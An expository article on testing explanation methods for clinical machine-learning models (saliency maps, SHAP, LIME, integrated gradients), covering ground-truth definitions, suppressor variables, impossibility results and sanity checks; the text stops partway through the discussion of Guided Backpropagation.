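# Testing explanations of healthcare AI models when the right explanation is unknown

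## Explanations of clinical models and the missing reference

A clinical prediction model is a program that uses a patient's data to estimate something a clinician wants to know, such as whether a disease is present or how likely the patient is to die within five years. Developers build most current models with machine learning, fitting them to thousands of past cases instead of writing the rules by hand. Clinicians mostly use these models through decision support software. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes uses ranging from diagnosing melanoma to detecting cardiac arrests in emergency phone calls. Many of the most accurate models are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell why a network made a prediction by reading its weights.

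An explanation method takes a trained model and one of its predictions and returns a proposed account of what the prediction was based on. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who deploy high-risk systems be able to interpret the output, but it prescribes no particular method, as Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*. That leaves open how to tell whether a method works.

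In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional neural network (a network that slides small filters over an image, layer after layer) to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On new X-rays from the same two places, it reached an AUC of 0.931. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each place the AUC was lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The pooled figure was probably higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images, so a model gains a lot by identifying where an image comes from. Ranking patients by hospital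 alone, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images. Its heatmaps were bright in the corners, where radiology technicians place a small metal token on the patient. The study did not show that the pneumonia classifier used the token, but suppose that it did. A physician opens an X-ray and sees a high probability of pneumonia, explained by a heatmap that is bright on the token and almost blank over the lungs. Is that explanation right?

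### How four common methods work

The heatmap in the example is a saliency map, which is a feature attribution for an image. A feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a lab value, an importance score. Four methods of computing feature attributions recur in the medical literature.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps. Each map responds to some visual pattern and roughly preserves where in the image the pattern lies. As Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) set out in *Grad-CAM*, the method computes the gradient of the pneumonia score with respect to every cell of every map, that is, how much the score would rise for a small rise in that cell. It averages the gradients over each map Aᵏ to get one weight αₖ, adds up the maps with those weights, and replaces negative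 totals with zero (an operation called ReLU):

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Software then stretches the result over the X-ray. The grid is small, 14 × 14 cells in two of the networks described, so the heatmap shows a blob rather than an outline.

Integrated gradients deals with a weakness of plain gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that raised the output. Their method therefore starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

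attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline.

LIME explains a model's prediction using only the model's inputs and outputs. To explain an image classification, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random sets of patches, and record the model's output for each altered copy. They then fit a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. For a patient record, the pieces are symptoms instead of patches. In their flu example, sneezing and headache count towards the prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

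SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP adds features to the prediction one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the expected output, and averages that credit over every possible order. Most models need a value for every input, including the features not yet added. One version of SHAP, called conditional, uses values typical of patients who share the features already added. Another, called interventional, draws the missing values without regard to those features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, describes a dispute over which version to prefer. Critics of the conditional version say it confuses association with causation, while critics of the interventional version object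 that it gives the model combinations of values that no real patient has.

### Four references for one heatmap

Hildt describes a project on early Alzheimer's disease in which researchers trained three neural networks to sort brain scans by stage of dementia. Each network was right more than 82% of the time, but LIME marked partly different brain regions for each. The networks may really rely on different regions, or LIME may have gotten some of them wrong, since it only approximates the model it explains. Deciding between these possibilities requires a reference, the correct answer against which to score the explanation, and the project had none. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier faced the same problem when no empirical test they could think of distinguished a faulty model from a faulty attribution method.

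The usual name for the reference is "ground truth", and researchers use the phrase for at least four different things.

The right explanation can mean one that matches what the model computes. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) define the correct explanation as the features that influence the prediction, whether or not the model has learned anything true about the world. They measure the importance of a part S of the input x as f(x) − f(x without S), where f is the model's output. Suppose a classifier's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2 when someone erases a token from a chest image, but hardly changes when someone erases the shadow in the lung. By this definition, a heatmap that highlights the token is right.

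Even this reference does not always determine a single number for each feature. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole rise to x₁, while the Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the features can be changed from baseline to input, credits half to each. Although the function is fully known, Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

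One can also judge an explanation by whether the features it highlights carry information about the outcome in the data, regardless of whether the model uses them. By this standard the heatmap is again right for the pooled X-rays, because the token reveals the hospital, and the chance of a pneumonia label varies by hospital from about 1 in 80 to about 1 in 3. If the data came only from Mount Sinai and every technician there used the same token, the token would carry no information about the outcome, and the same heatmap over the same X-ray would be wrong even though the model had not changed. A model may also depend on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but helps it cancel noise in another feature (a suppressor variable).

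Physicians often use a different reference, the features that cause the disease or result from it. Pneumonia fills the air spaces of the lung with fluid, which shows up on the X-ray as a pale patch, or opacity. The metal token neither causes pneumonia nor results from it, so the heatmap is wrong by this reference.

Finally, the reference can be whatever an expert would mark. A radiologist would outline the opacity and ignore the token, so the heatmap is wrong by this reference too. Here the expert's marking matches the causal account, but the two can differ because experts can overlook a real sign or trust a false one.

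The table gives the verdicts for a classifier that decides by the token alone. For comparison, it includes a second heatmap that is bright on the opacity.

| Reference | Heatmap on the token | Heatmap on the lung opacity |
|---|---|---|
| What the model computes | Right | Wrong |
| Features that carry information in the pooled data | Right | Right |
| Causes and results of the disease | Wrong | Right |
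| What a radiologist would mark | Wrong | Right |

The last column is the worrying one because a method that always highlighted the opacity, regardless of what the model did, would score well against three of the four references, even though its explanation of this model would be wrong every time.

The relevant reference depends on what the user wants to know. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) compares a regulator who wants to know whether race or sex unduly affects decisions, a physician who worries that a model relies on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer who wants to prune inputs that a model never uses. It argues that no single explanation can answer all three questions. Most attribution methods aim to answer the developer's question, while the other two also require knowledge of how the data arose.

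In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed that changing the reference can reverse the ranking of two methods. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference of people in an American health survey. Body mass index (BMI) was not an input. Interventional SHAP gave BMI no credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some because BMI correlates with the features the model uses, which is a mistake if the explanation is meant to describe the model.

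The team then took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, plus noise. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. This time the conditional version recovered more of the 40 genes, because it spread credit to genes that the model had dropped, and some of those were among the 40. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither version is better in general. The experiment also shows how much a benchmark result depends on a choice that its designers may not have stated.

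### Why each reference is hard to obtain in healthcare

We may choose one of the four references and still be unable to obtain it. Anyone with access to the model can in principle measure what it computes by altering an X-ray and running the model again. But erasing part of an image means replacing it with something else, which may look unlike anything in the training data. Medical images also repeat the same information in many places. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough for the second network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. If a classifier identifies the hospital from features all over the image, covering the token might barely change its output, even though the hospital still determines that output.

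Gaps in medical knowledge limit the causal reference. Researchers only partly understand the mechanisms of many diseases, and *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) adds that medicine uses several models of causality, depending on the context and the intervention, while AI systems rely largely on statistical association. More records of the same kind do not fill these gaps. If fever and white-cell count rise together across a million patients, fever could be raising the count, the count could be raising the fever, or an infection could be raising both. Haufe and colleagues note that, in general, observational data alone do not determine the causal model behind them. Experiments can help, but researchers cannot randomly assign patients to have pneumonia.

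Clinical data also record what clinicians did. A pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, is often treated with a drain, a tube through the chest wall. In the NIH collection, many of the X-rays that show a pneumothorax also show the drain. The drain is evidence of the disease and even results from it, because a doctor decided to treat it. But a model that relied on the drain would miss the untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

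The choice of scanner can be similarly related to the diagnosis. At Mount Sinai, patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department had portable X-rays, and pneumonia was more common among those from the wards (41.1%) than among those from the emergency department (32.8%). The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished their images without error. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek and Erion (2020) trained a classifier to be insensitive to another such trace, the direction in which the beam passes through the chest. This improved its performance on X-rays from another hospital.

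A language-processing program extracted the pneumonia labels for the 42,396 Mount Sinai X-rays from the radiologists' written reports, and nobody re-examined the images for pneumonia. In a test on 122 reports, the program found 34 of the 41 that were positive for pneumonia and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81. It also counted a report as positive when the radiologist raised pneumonia only as a possibility, and radiologists differ in how readily they do that. A diagnosis also depends on the patient's symptoms, not just on the X-ray. So when a feature "carries information about pneumonia" in such data, that information is about what a radiologist chose to write.

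Experts' judgements are no more stable in some other fields. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses plasma cells in bone marrow smears, which pathologists classify to diagnose the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It gives the instability of the labels as one reason why a benchmark score cannot settle whether an AI system for this task is right.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

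Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, while plausibility is how well it matches what a human expert would expect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting explanations, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they want human annotations kept out of any test of faithfulness. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) applies the same rule to medical images.

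The two properties can conflict. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on them will learn to use the cross as a shortcut. A saliency map that highlights the cross is faithful, but users will consider it bad.

The terms used here are easy to misread. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes a scorecard for explanations. It defines plausibility as closeness to "ground truth", meaning a human explanation, and scores fidelity separately. In its demonstration on synthetic mammograms, one heatmap method (Ablation CAM) overlapped with the lesions much better than another (Eigen CAM), so it was more plausible. This overlap would be evidence of faithfulness only if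 one already knew that the detector relied on the lesions.

Much of the older evidence for explanation methods relies on explanations looking reasonable. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, describes a common habit of showing a few reasonable-looking examples, possibly cherry-picked. But a faithful map will look reasonable if the model is accurate because it relies on the lesion, and absurd if the model relies on a hospital token, so judging maps by how reasonable they look partly measures how good the model is.

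Explanations can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions than they would without the explanations, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

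Plausibility still matters, because a clinician has to be able to make sense of an explanation before using it. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) treats plausibility as important but dispensable in biomedicine, and puts faithfulness first. The pneumonia example supports that order, because a physician who sees the token highlighted has reason to distrust the prediction, whereas a plausible but false highlight on the lung would give them reason to trust it.

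### Why a sanity check can refute but not confirm

Without a reference, researchers can still test for properties that any adequate explanation must have. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests whether an explanation changes when random numbers replace the model's weights, which encode what it learned in training. An explanation that is useful for finding faults in the model should change. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot depend on what the model learned, and the method fails. A method that passes may still be inadequate, because the test checks only a necessary condition.

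An explanation method can pass the randomisation test and still be wrong. For the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient gives the explanation (w₁, w₂), which correctly describes how sensitive the output is to each feature. A faulty method that returns the two numbers in the wrong order, (w₂, w₁), passes the test because its output changes whenever the weights change, but it is wrong about both features whenever w₁ and w₂ differ.

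The same asymmetry holds for checks on the inputs. If we assume that similar X-rays with similar predictions should have similar explanations, one pair that breaks this rule counts against the method, but proving that the rule always holds would require checking a vast number of pairs. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that because every explanation simplifies the model, a determined search will always find a case where it fails, and a field that only collects such failures will end up rejecting every method. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

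A refutation also requires that every correct explanation would meet the condition. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight-randomisation test depend on the data. On tasks redesigned for the paper to remove this influence, two gradient-based methods passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. A failure may therefore come from the choice of images and task rather than from the explanation method.

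Passing several different checks is better evidence for an explanation method than passing one, because each can catch faults that the others miss. For instance, Sundararajan and colleagues require that a feature the model does not use receive an attribution of zero. If w₂ is zero in the linear example, the method with the swapped weights fails this second check because it assigns all the attribution to the unused feature x₂. A method that returned (w₁², w₂²) would pass both checks but still show a feature that lowers the risk of disease as one that raises it.

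## Mathematical results on what feature attributions can show

For a simple enough problem, researchers can calculate how an explanation method behaves without running an experiment. They specify how the data arise, so they know which features are related to the outcome. They then derive the best possible model and calculate what the method will return for it. Several widely used methods have problems even with only two features.

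### A feature that helps without being informative

The example comes from Haufe and colleagues. Half of the patients have a disease (Y = 1) and half do not (Y = −1). The model receives two features:

X₁ = Y + H₁

X₂ = H₂

H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. X₁ contains the outcome plus noise. X₂ contains only noise, so X₂ alone would not help a doctor tell whether a patient was ill. But because the two noise terms are correlated, X₂ helps estimate the noise in X₁.

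Haufe and colleagues give a clinical example. Suppose a disease is more common in people with high blood pressure but equally common at every age. Because blood pressure rises with age, the same reading is more suspicious in a 30-year-old than in an 80-year-old, and a good model will correct for age. Here X₁ is blood pressure and X₂ is age, which is a suppressor variable. Each is measured as the difference from its average.

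A linear model makes the correction by subtracting some multiple b of X₂ from X₁:

X₁ − bX₂ = Y + (H₁ − bH₂)

Subtracting bX₂ from X₁ changes only the noise, because X₂ contains no Y. The noise variance becomes s₁² − 2bcs₁s₂ + b²s₂², which is smallest at b = cs₁/s₂. The best linear model therefore has weights proportional to (1, −cs₁/s₂). The weight on X₂ is zero only if the two noises are uncorrelated.

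With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, b is about 1.01. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are about 0.70 for X₁ and −0.71 for X₂, so X₂ gets the larger weight in absolute value even though it carries no information about the disease. A classifier that uses X₁ alone is right for about 87% of patients. Adding X₂ cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288 and raises the accuracy to about 97%.

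The relative size of the two weights depends on the features' units, but no choice of units makes the weight on X₂ zero. If we rescaled both features to the same spread, the weight on X₂ would be about half the weight on X₁. In other versions of the example, it is more than twice as large.

A patient with X₁ = 0.5 and X₂ = 1.2 has somewhat raised blood pressure and is well above average age. Based on blood pressure alone, the probability of disease is 78%. Based on both blood pressure and age, it is below 1%, because age accounts for the high reading. The model's output is 0.70 × 0.5 − 0.71 × 1.2, or about −0.50, and a negative output means no disease.

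### The statistical association property

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) argue that an explanation of this prediction should not call age important, because of how people understand the word "important". They describe a marker whose normal level differs between men and women, for a disease that is equally common in both. A good model corrects for sex, but a clinician who sees sex listed as important may conclude that it is correlated with the disease, or even causes it.

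Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, Y. A method has this "statistical association property" if every feature it gives a non-zero importance (beyond what chance would produce) is statistically dependent on Y. The property doesn't require a method to give importance to every feature that depends on Y, so a useless method that scored every feature zero would satisfy it. It also allows a method to mark shortcuts as important, such as the metal token in the pooled pneumonia X-rays.

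In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) work out how common methods treat X₂ in the two-feature example. The table shows the methods' results for the older patient with raised blood pressure.

| Method | What it computes | Result for X₂ (age) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the output for a small rise in the feature | −0.71 |
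| Integrated gradients | Gradients accumulated from a baseline of (0, 0) | −0.85 |
| SHAP, interventional | Shapley value, with missing values drawn regardless of the other features | −0.85 |
| SHAP, conditional | Shapley value, with missing values typical of similar patients | −0.44 |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output as one feature varies and the others keep their usual spread | A line with slope −0.71 |
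| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to the features that reaches the decision boundary | Lower X₂ from 1.20 to 0.84 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature among patients | 0.51 |
| M-plot | Average output among patients who share a value of the feature | A flat line |
| FIRM | Spread of the averages in the M-plot | 0 |
| Pattern | Covariance between the feature and the output | 0 |

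Only the last three methods satisfy the property here. LIME also fails, because it approximates the model with a linear one, and this model is already linear. In the version updated in April 2026, Haufe and colleagues add layer-wise relevance propagation to the methods that fail. It passes relevance backwards through a network from output to input, and on a linear model it reduces to the weights. Whether Shapley values satisfy the property depends on what quantity they divide among the features. If it is the share of variance that the full model explains, X₂ gets zero.

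For this patient, interventional SHAP assigns +0.35 to blood pressure and −0.85 to age. A reader could easily take this to mean that the patient is probably healthy mainly because they are old, and then conclude that old age protects against the disease.

A counterexample with two features and normally distributed noise does not show how often the problem arises in hospital data. Haufe and colleagues believe that suppressors are widespread in real data. Wilming and colleagues accept that real suppressors will seldom be perfectly unrelated to the outcome, and that when they are related to it, the correct score is unclear.

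### Removal tests and simple models

A removal test, which hides a feature and measures how much worse the model does, would not catch the error. If we set the weight on X₂ to zero, accuracy falls from 97% to 87%. If we shuffle the patients' ages instead, it falls to about 81%, which is worse than not using age at all, because the model now corrects each patient's blood pressure for somebody else's age. Age looks important in both cases, so an attribution method that gives it a high score will seem faithful, and one that gives it zero will seem to have missed something.

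The test measures a real loss when it hides a feature, but it does not show whether the model lost information about the disease or its means of removing noise from another feature. Many attribution methods, including the Shapley value, also work by hiding features, so they have the same limitation as the tests meant to check them.

A simpler model does not solve the problem either. The model in the example has only two weights, both visible, and is still easy to misread. If the noises in the two features were independent, the same weights of 0.70 and −0.71 would mean that X₂ tends to be lower in people with the disease. Telling which reading is right requires knowing how the features are correlated. The example also applies to generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature and which many researchers consider interpretable by design, because a linear model is an additive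 model whose curves are straight lines. Forcing most weights to zero leaves fewer features to examine, but a remaining feature may still be a suppressor.

### True to the model or true to the data

However, the attribution of −0.85 is meant to describe the model, not the disease, and it correctly describes the model's dependence on age. If someone changes the age in the patient's record and leaves the blood pressure as it is, the prediction changes.

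Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) formalize this reply in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a patient's real characteristics from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The numbers cause the output, regardless of the causal relations among the patient's characteristics. To find the effect of one number, we should set it and leave the others at their usual distribution, as interventional SHAP does. In their example, two yes-or-no features always have the same value, and the model returns the first. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average. Conditional SHAP attributes ¼ to each feature even though the model ignores the second, while interventional SHAP attributes the whole ½ to the first.

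Editing the age in our patient's record changes the prediction, but if a real person grew older, their blood pressure would tend to rise too, and the effects of the two changes on the prediction would tend to cancel. Across all patients, the model's output is unrelated to age. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, X₁ = Y − X₂ and the cancellation is exact. The best model adds the two features and recovers Y. Whether that model "uses" X₂ depends on whether we mean its formula or its predictions for real people.

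Chen and colleagues call an attribution "true to the model" if it describes the model's formula and "true to the data" if it reflects the relationships among the features. Besides the mortality and leukaemia experiments, they tested the two versions of SHAP on a model of loan defaults. They set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, as expected when the goal is to change a particular model's output. As an alternative to conditional SHAP for discovering genes, they trained a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Interventional SHAP recovered more of the true genes from this model than from the sparse one. Fitting the model took seconds, whereas the preparatory calculations for conditional SHAP took six hours.

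Conditional SHAP, the "true to the data" version, can misrepresent the disease. In the table, it gives age −0.44 and blood pressure only −0.06, because it measures how much we learn from a patient's age when we may already know their blood pressure. Among people with the same blood pressure, the older ones are less likely to have the disease.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that this happens even when there is no model to misdescribe. They imagine a patient who ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose depends on both diabetes and breakfast:

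glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

The average carbohydrate intake is 60, and 15% of patients have diabetes. With a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 87% if the patient's intake was 40 and about 1% if it was 80. A big breakfast therefore gets a negative Shapley value for diabetes when the values are calculated from these true probabilities. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes. At a fixed glucose reading, the more of it carbohydrates account for, the less diabetes is needed to explain the rest, so the two causes become associated although neither affects the other.

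The same effect can make a real risk factor look protective. In a second simulation, Martin and Haufe predict diabetes from glucose, long-term average blood sugar and BMI. By itself, a high BMI is associated with more diabetes. But in the Shapley values, a high BMI appears to lower the risk, because BMI and diabetes both raise the two sugar measurements.

The proposed remedy, cc-Shapley, calculates what we learn from one feature after setting the others by intervention instead of observing them. Breakfast then gets a score of zero, and BMI again appears as a risk factor. But calculating the effect of an intervention requires a causal diagram that includes every common cause, and for many diseases nobody can draw one with confidence. The method also needs much more computation as the number of features grows, and in its present form it does not work on images, because a given pixel means something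 different in each picture.

### What attributions reveal about the model itself

Even if an attribution describes the model's function, it is a separate question how much it reveals about that function. A clinician may want to know whether the predicted risk would fall if the patient's blood pressure were a little lower, or whether the prediction would change at all if the token on the X-ray looked different. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, in general, using SHAP or integrated gradients to answer such questions is no better than flipping a coin.

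The proof covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus a baseline output, which can be the average over a set of patients. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their supporters often cite as strengths.

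The setting must also meet two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of the patient in question. The class of possible models must be rich enough that a model can behave in any given way inside that neighbourhood while following any straight-line segments we choose outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

If a model has a single input, such as a lab value, completeness requires its attribution to equal the patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk in the baseline population. Suppose two models both predict a 30% risk for a patient, but around this patient's lab value, the predicted risk rises with the lab value in model A and falls in model B. Both averages can be brought to 30% by changing only the predictions for people whose lab values are far from the patient's. Both models then give the lab value an attribution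 of zero, although a slightly higher value would raise the patient's predicted risk in model A and lower it in model B. If those distant predictions in model A are instead changed to make the average 10%, the attribution becomes 20 percentage points, even though the predictions around this patient's lab value stay the same. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

In the theorem, using an attribution is like running a diagnostic test on the model. The user sees the attribution and must decide which of two ways the model behaves near the patient. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of a correct answer in each case, for whichever model the user's rule handles worst. They add up to 1 for a coin flip, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based only on a complete and linear attribution can exceed that total.

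A positive attribution does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero does not mean that the output does not depend on the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that used Shapley values near zero to conclude that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. That conclusion may be true, but the theorem shows that the Shapley values were not enough to establish it.

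Bilodeau and colleagues also studied attributions outside the worst case, since nobody trains a model to be deceptive far away from the patient and a worst-case result may not apply to ordinary networks. They proved that for a simple family of one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved single features by up to 10% of their range, recorded how the model's output changed, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

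These experiments are weaker evidence for medicine than the theorem. None of the datasets contained patient records or medical scans, and each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, whereas a radiologist asks about regions. The experiments do show that the problem can arise with normally trained networks.

The result does not apply to every question. If the model is linear, most methods describe its behaviour correctly. The gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a small enough change, since it does not depend on a baseline. Anyone who can run the model can also test a change directly, without an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this needs for a watermark of ten pixels, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. About 20,000 runs can detect whether a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity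 and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this test is only practical for a narrow question.

Correlated features also make it difficult to rank features by importance. Urea and creatinine in the blood both rise when the kidneys fail, so two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. If a hospital retrains its model and the new one relies on the other feature, the ranking has to change or it will be wrong about one of the two models. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 paper with a computer-checked proof, proves that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it puts every feature in order. One way to avoid the problem is to report that the data do not settle which of the two features matters more.

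### Methods designed to reject suppressors

Pattern is the oldest of the methods built to give suppressors a score of zero. It takes a trained linear model and scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, instead of by its weight. In the blood pressure example, the output is proportional to X₁ − 1.01X₂. The covariance of X₂ with X₁ is 0.506, and the covariance of X₂ with 1.01X₂ is also 0.506, so they cancel and age scores zero. Blood pressure scores about 0.91.

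The cancellation requires a model that has removed the noise completely. Developers often shrink a model's weights to stop it from fitting chance patterns in the training data. A model with weights in the proportion (1, −0.5) would correct for only half of the effect of age, so its output would still be correlated with age and Pattern would give age a score. Pattern also gives a score to any feature correlated with the output, even one the model never reads. That is an error by the standard of Janzing and colleagues, so a user has to decide beforehand which of the two mistakes matters more.

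PatternGAM extends the idea to generalised additive models. As Martin and Haufe describe it, the method fits each feature to the outcome separately, so that the other features cannot distort the result. However, it can miss features that are informative only in combination. Suppose that a disease occurs when two genes are both active or both inactive, and that each gene is active in half of the population. The two genes together determine the disease, but neither is associated with it alone, so a method that considers them separately will give both an importance of zero. Taken literally, the statistical association property requires this result, which is a weakness of the property as a general definition of importance.

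Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to keep such combinations. Their method, PatternLocal, first uses LIME or a similar method to fit a linear model around the case in question. It then goes back to the real training data, gives more weight to cases that resemble this one, and calculates

score of feature j = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

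where ỹ is the output of the local linear model and λ is a small number that keeps the estimate stable. This is Pattern applied to a neighbourhood.

They illustrate it with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent. The outcome depends only on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so x₃ is a suppressor that helps to remove d from the other two. In a simulation, LIME, SHAP and the gradient all gave x₃ considerable importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none and still gave importance to x₁ and x₂. In theory, PatternLocal's score for x₃ is exactly zero if the correlations among nearby cases are the same as in the whole dataset. The correlations differ in a very narrow neighbourhood, and PatternLocal can then give x₃ importance again.

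On synthetic images with small geometric shapes hidden in noise, PatternLocal located the informative pixels better than the other attribution methods in the non-linear tasks. In one of these tasks, where the shapes moved and rotated and the noise was correlated, two edge-detection filters did as well or better, even though they do not use the model. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the shapes' sharp outlines and report that the filters lost their advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions.

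The researchers who tested PatternLocal tuned every method's settings on separate validation images by comparing the explanations with the known correct explanation. A hospital using PatternLocal on its own scans would not have a known correct explanation to use for tuning. It would also need access to representative training data with enough cases similar to each new patient, which privacy rules may prevent. For images, the same position has to show roughly the same anatomy in every scan. Standardised medical views often meet this condition, which ordinary photographs usually fail.

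## Tests that need no reference: randomising the model and repeating the explanation

The weight-randomisation test described earlier needs no reference. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, along with a second test that scrambles the training labels instead of the weights.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

The weight test starts with a trained network and its saliency map for an image. The researchers replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, compute the map again, and measure how similar it is to the original. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, this took 17 steps. In a variant, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others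 trained, to find out which layers the map depends on.

For the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network of the same design until it fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorising the images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a method's explanations stay the same when the diagnoses are shuffled, those explanations cannot have explained anything about how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

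Both tests need a measure of how similar two explanation maps are. Rank correlation compares how the maps order the pixels by importance. It is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. It is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for maps with no shared structure.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while Guided Backpropagation failed. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the calculation passes back through a ReLU, which produces cleaner pictures. Its maps hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, hardly changed either. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps of handwritten digits did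 change, but they still marked most of each digit as evidence for the network's answer.

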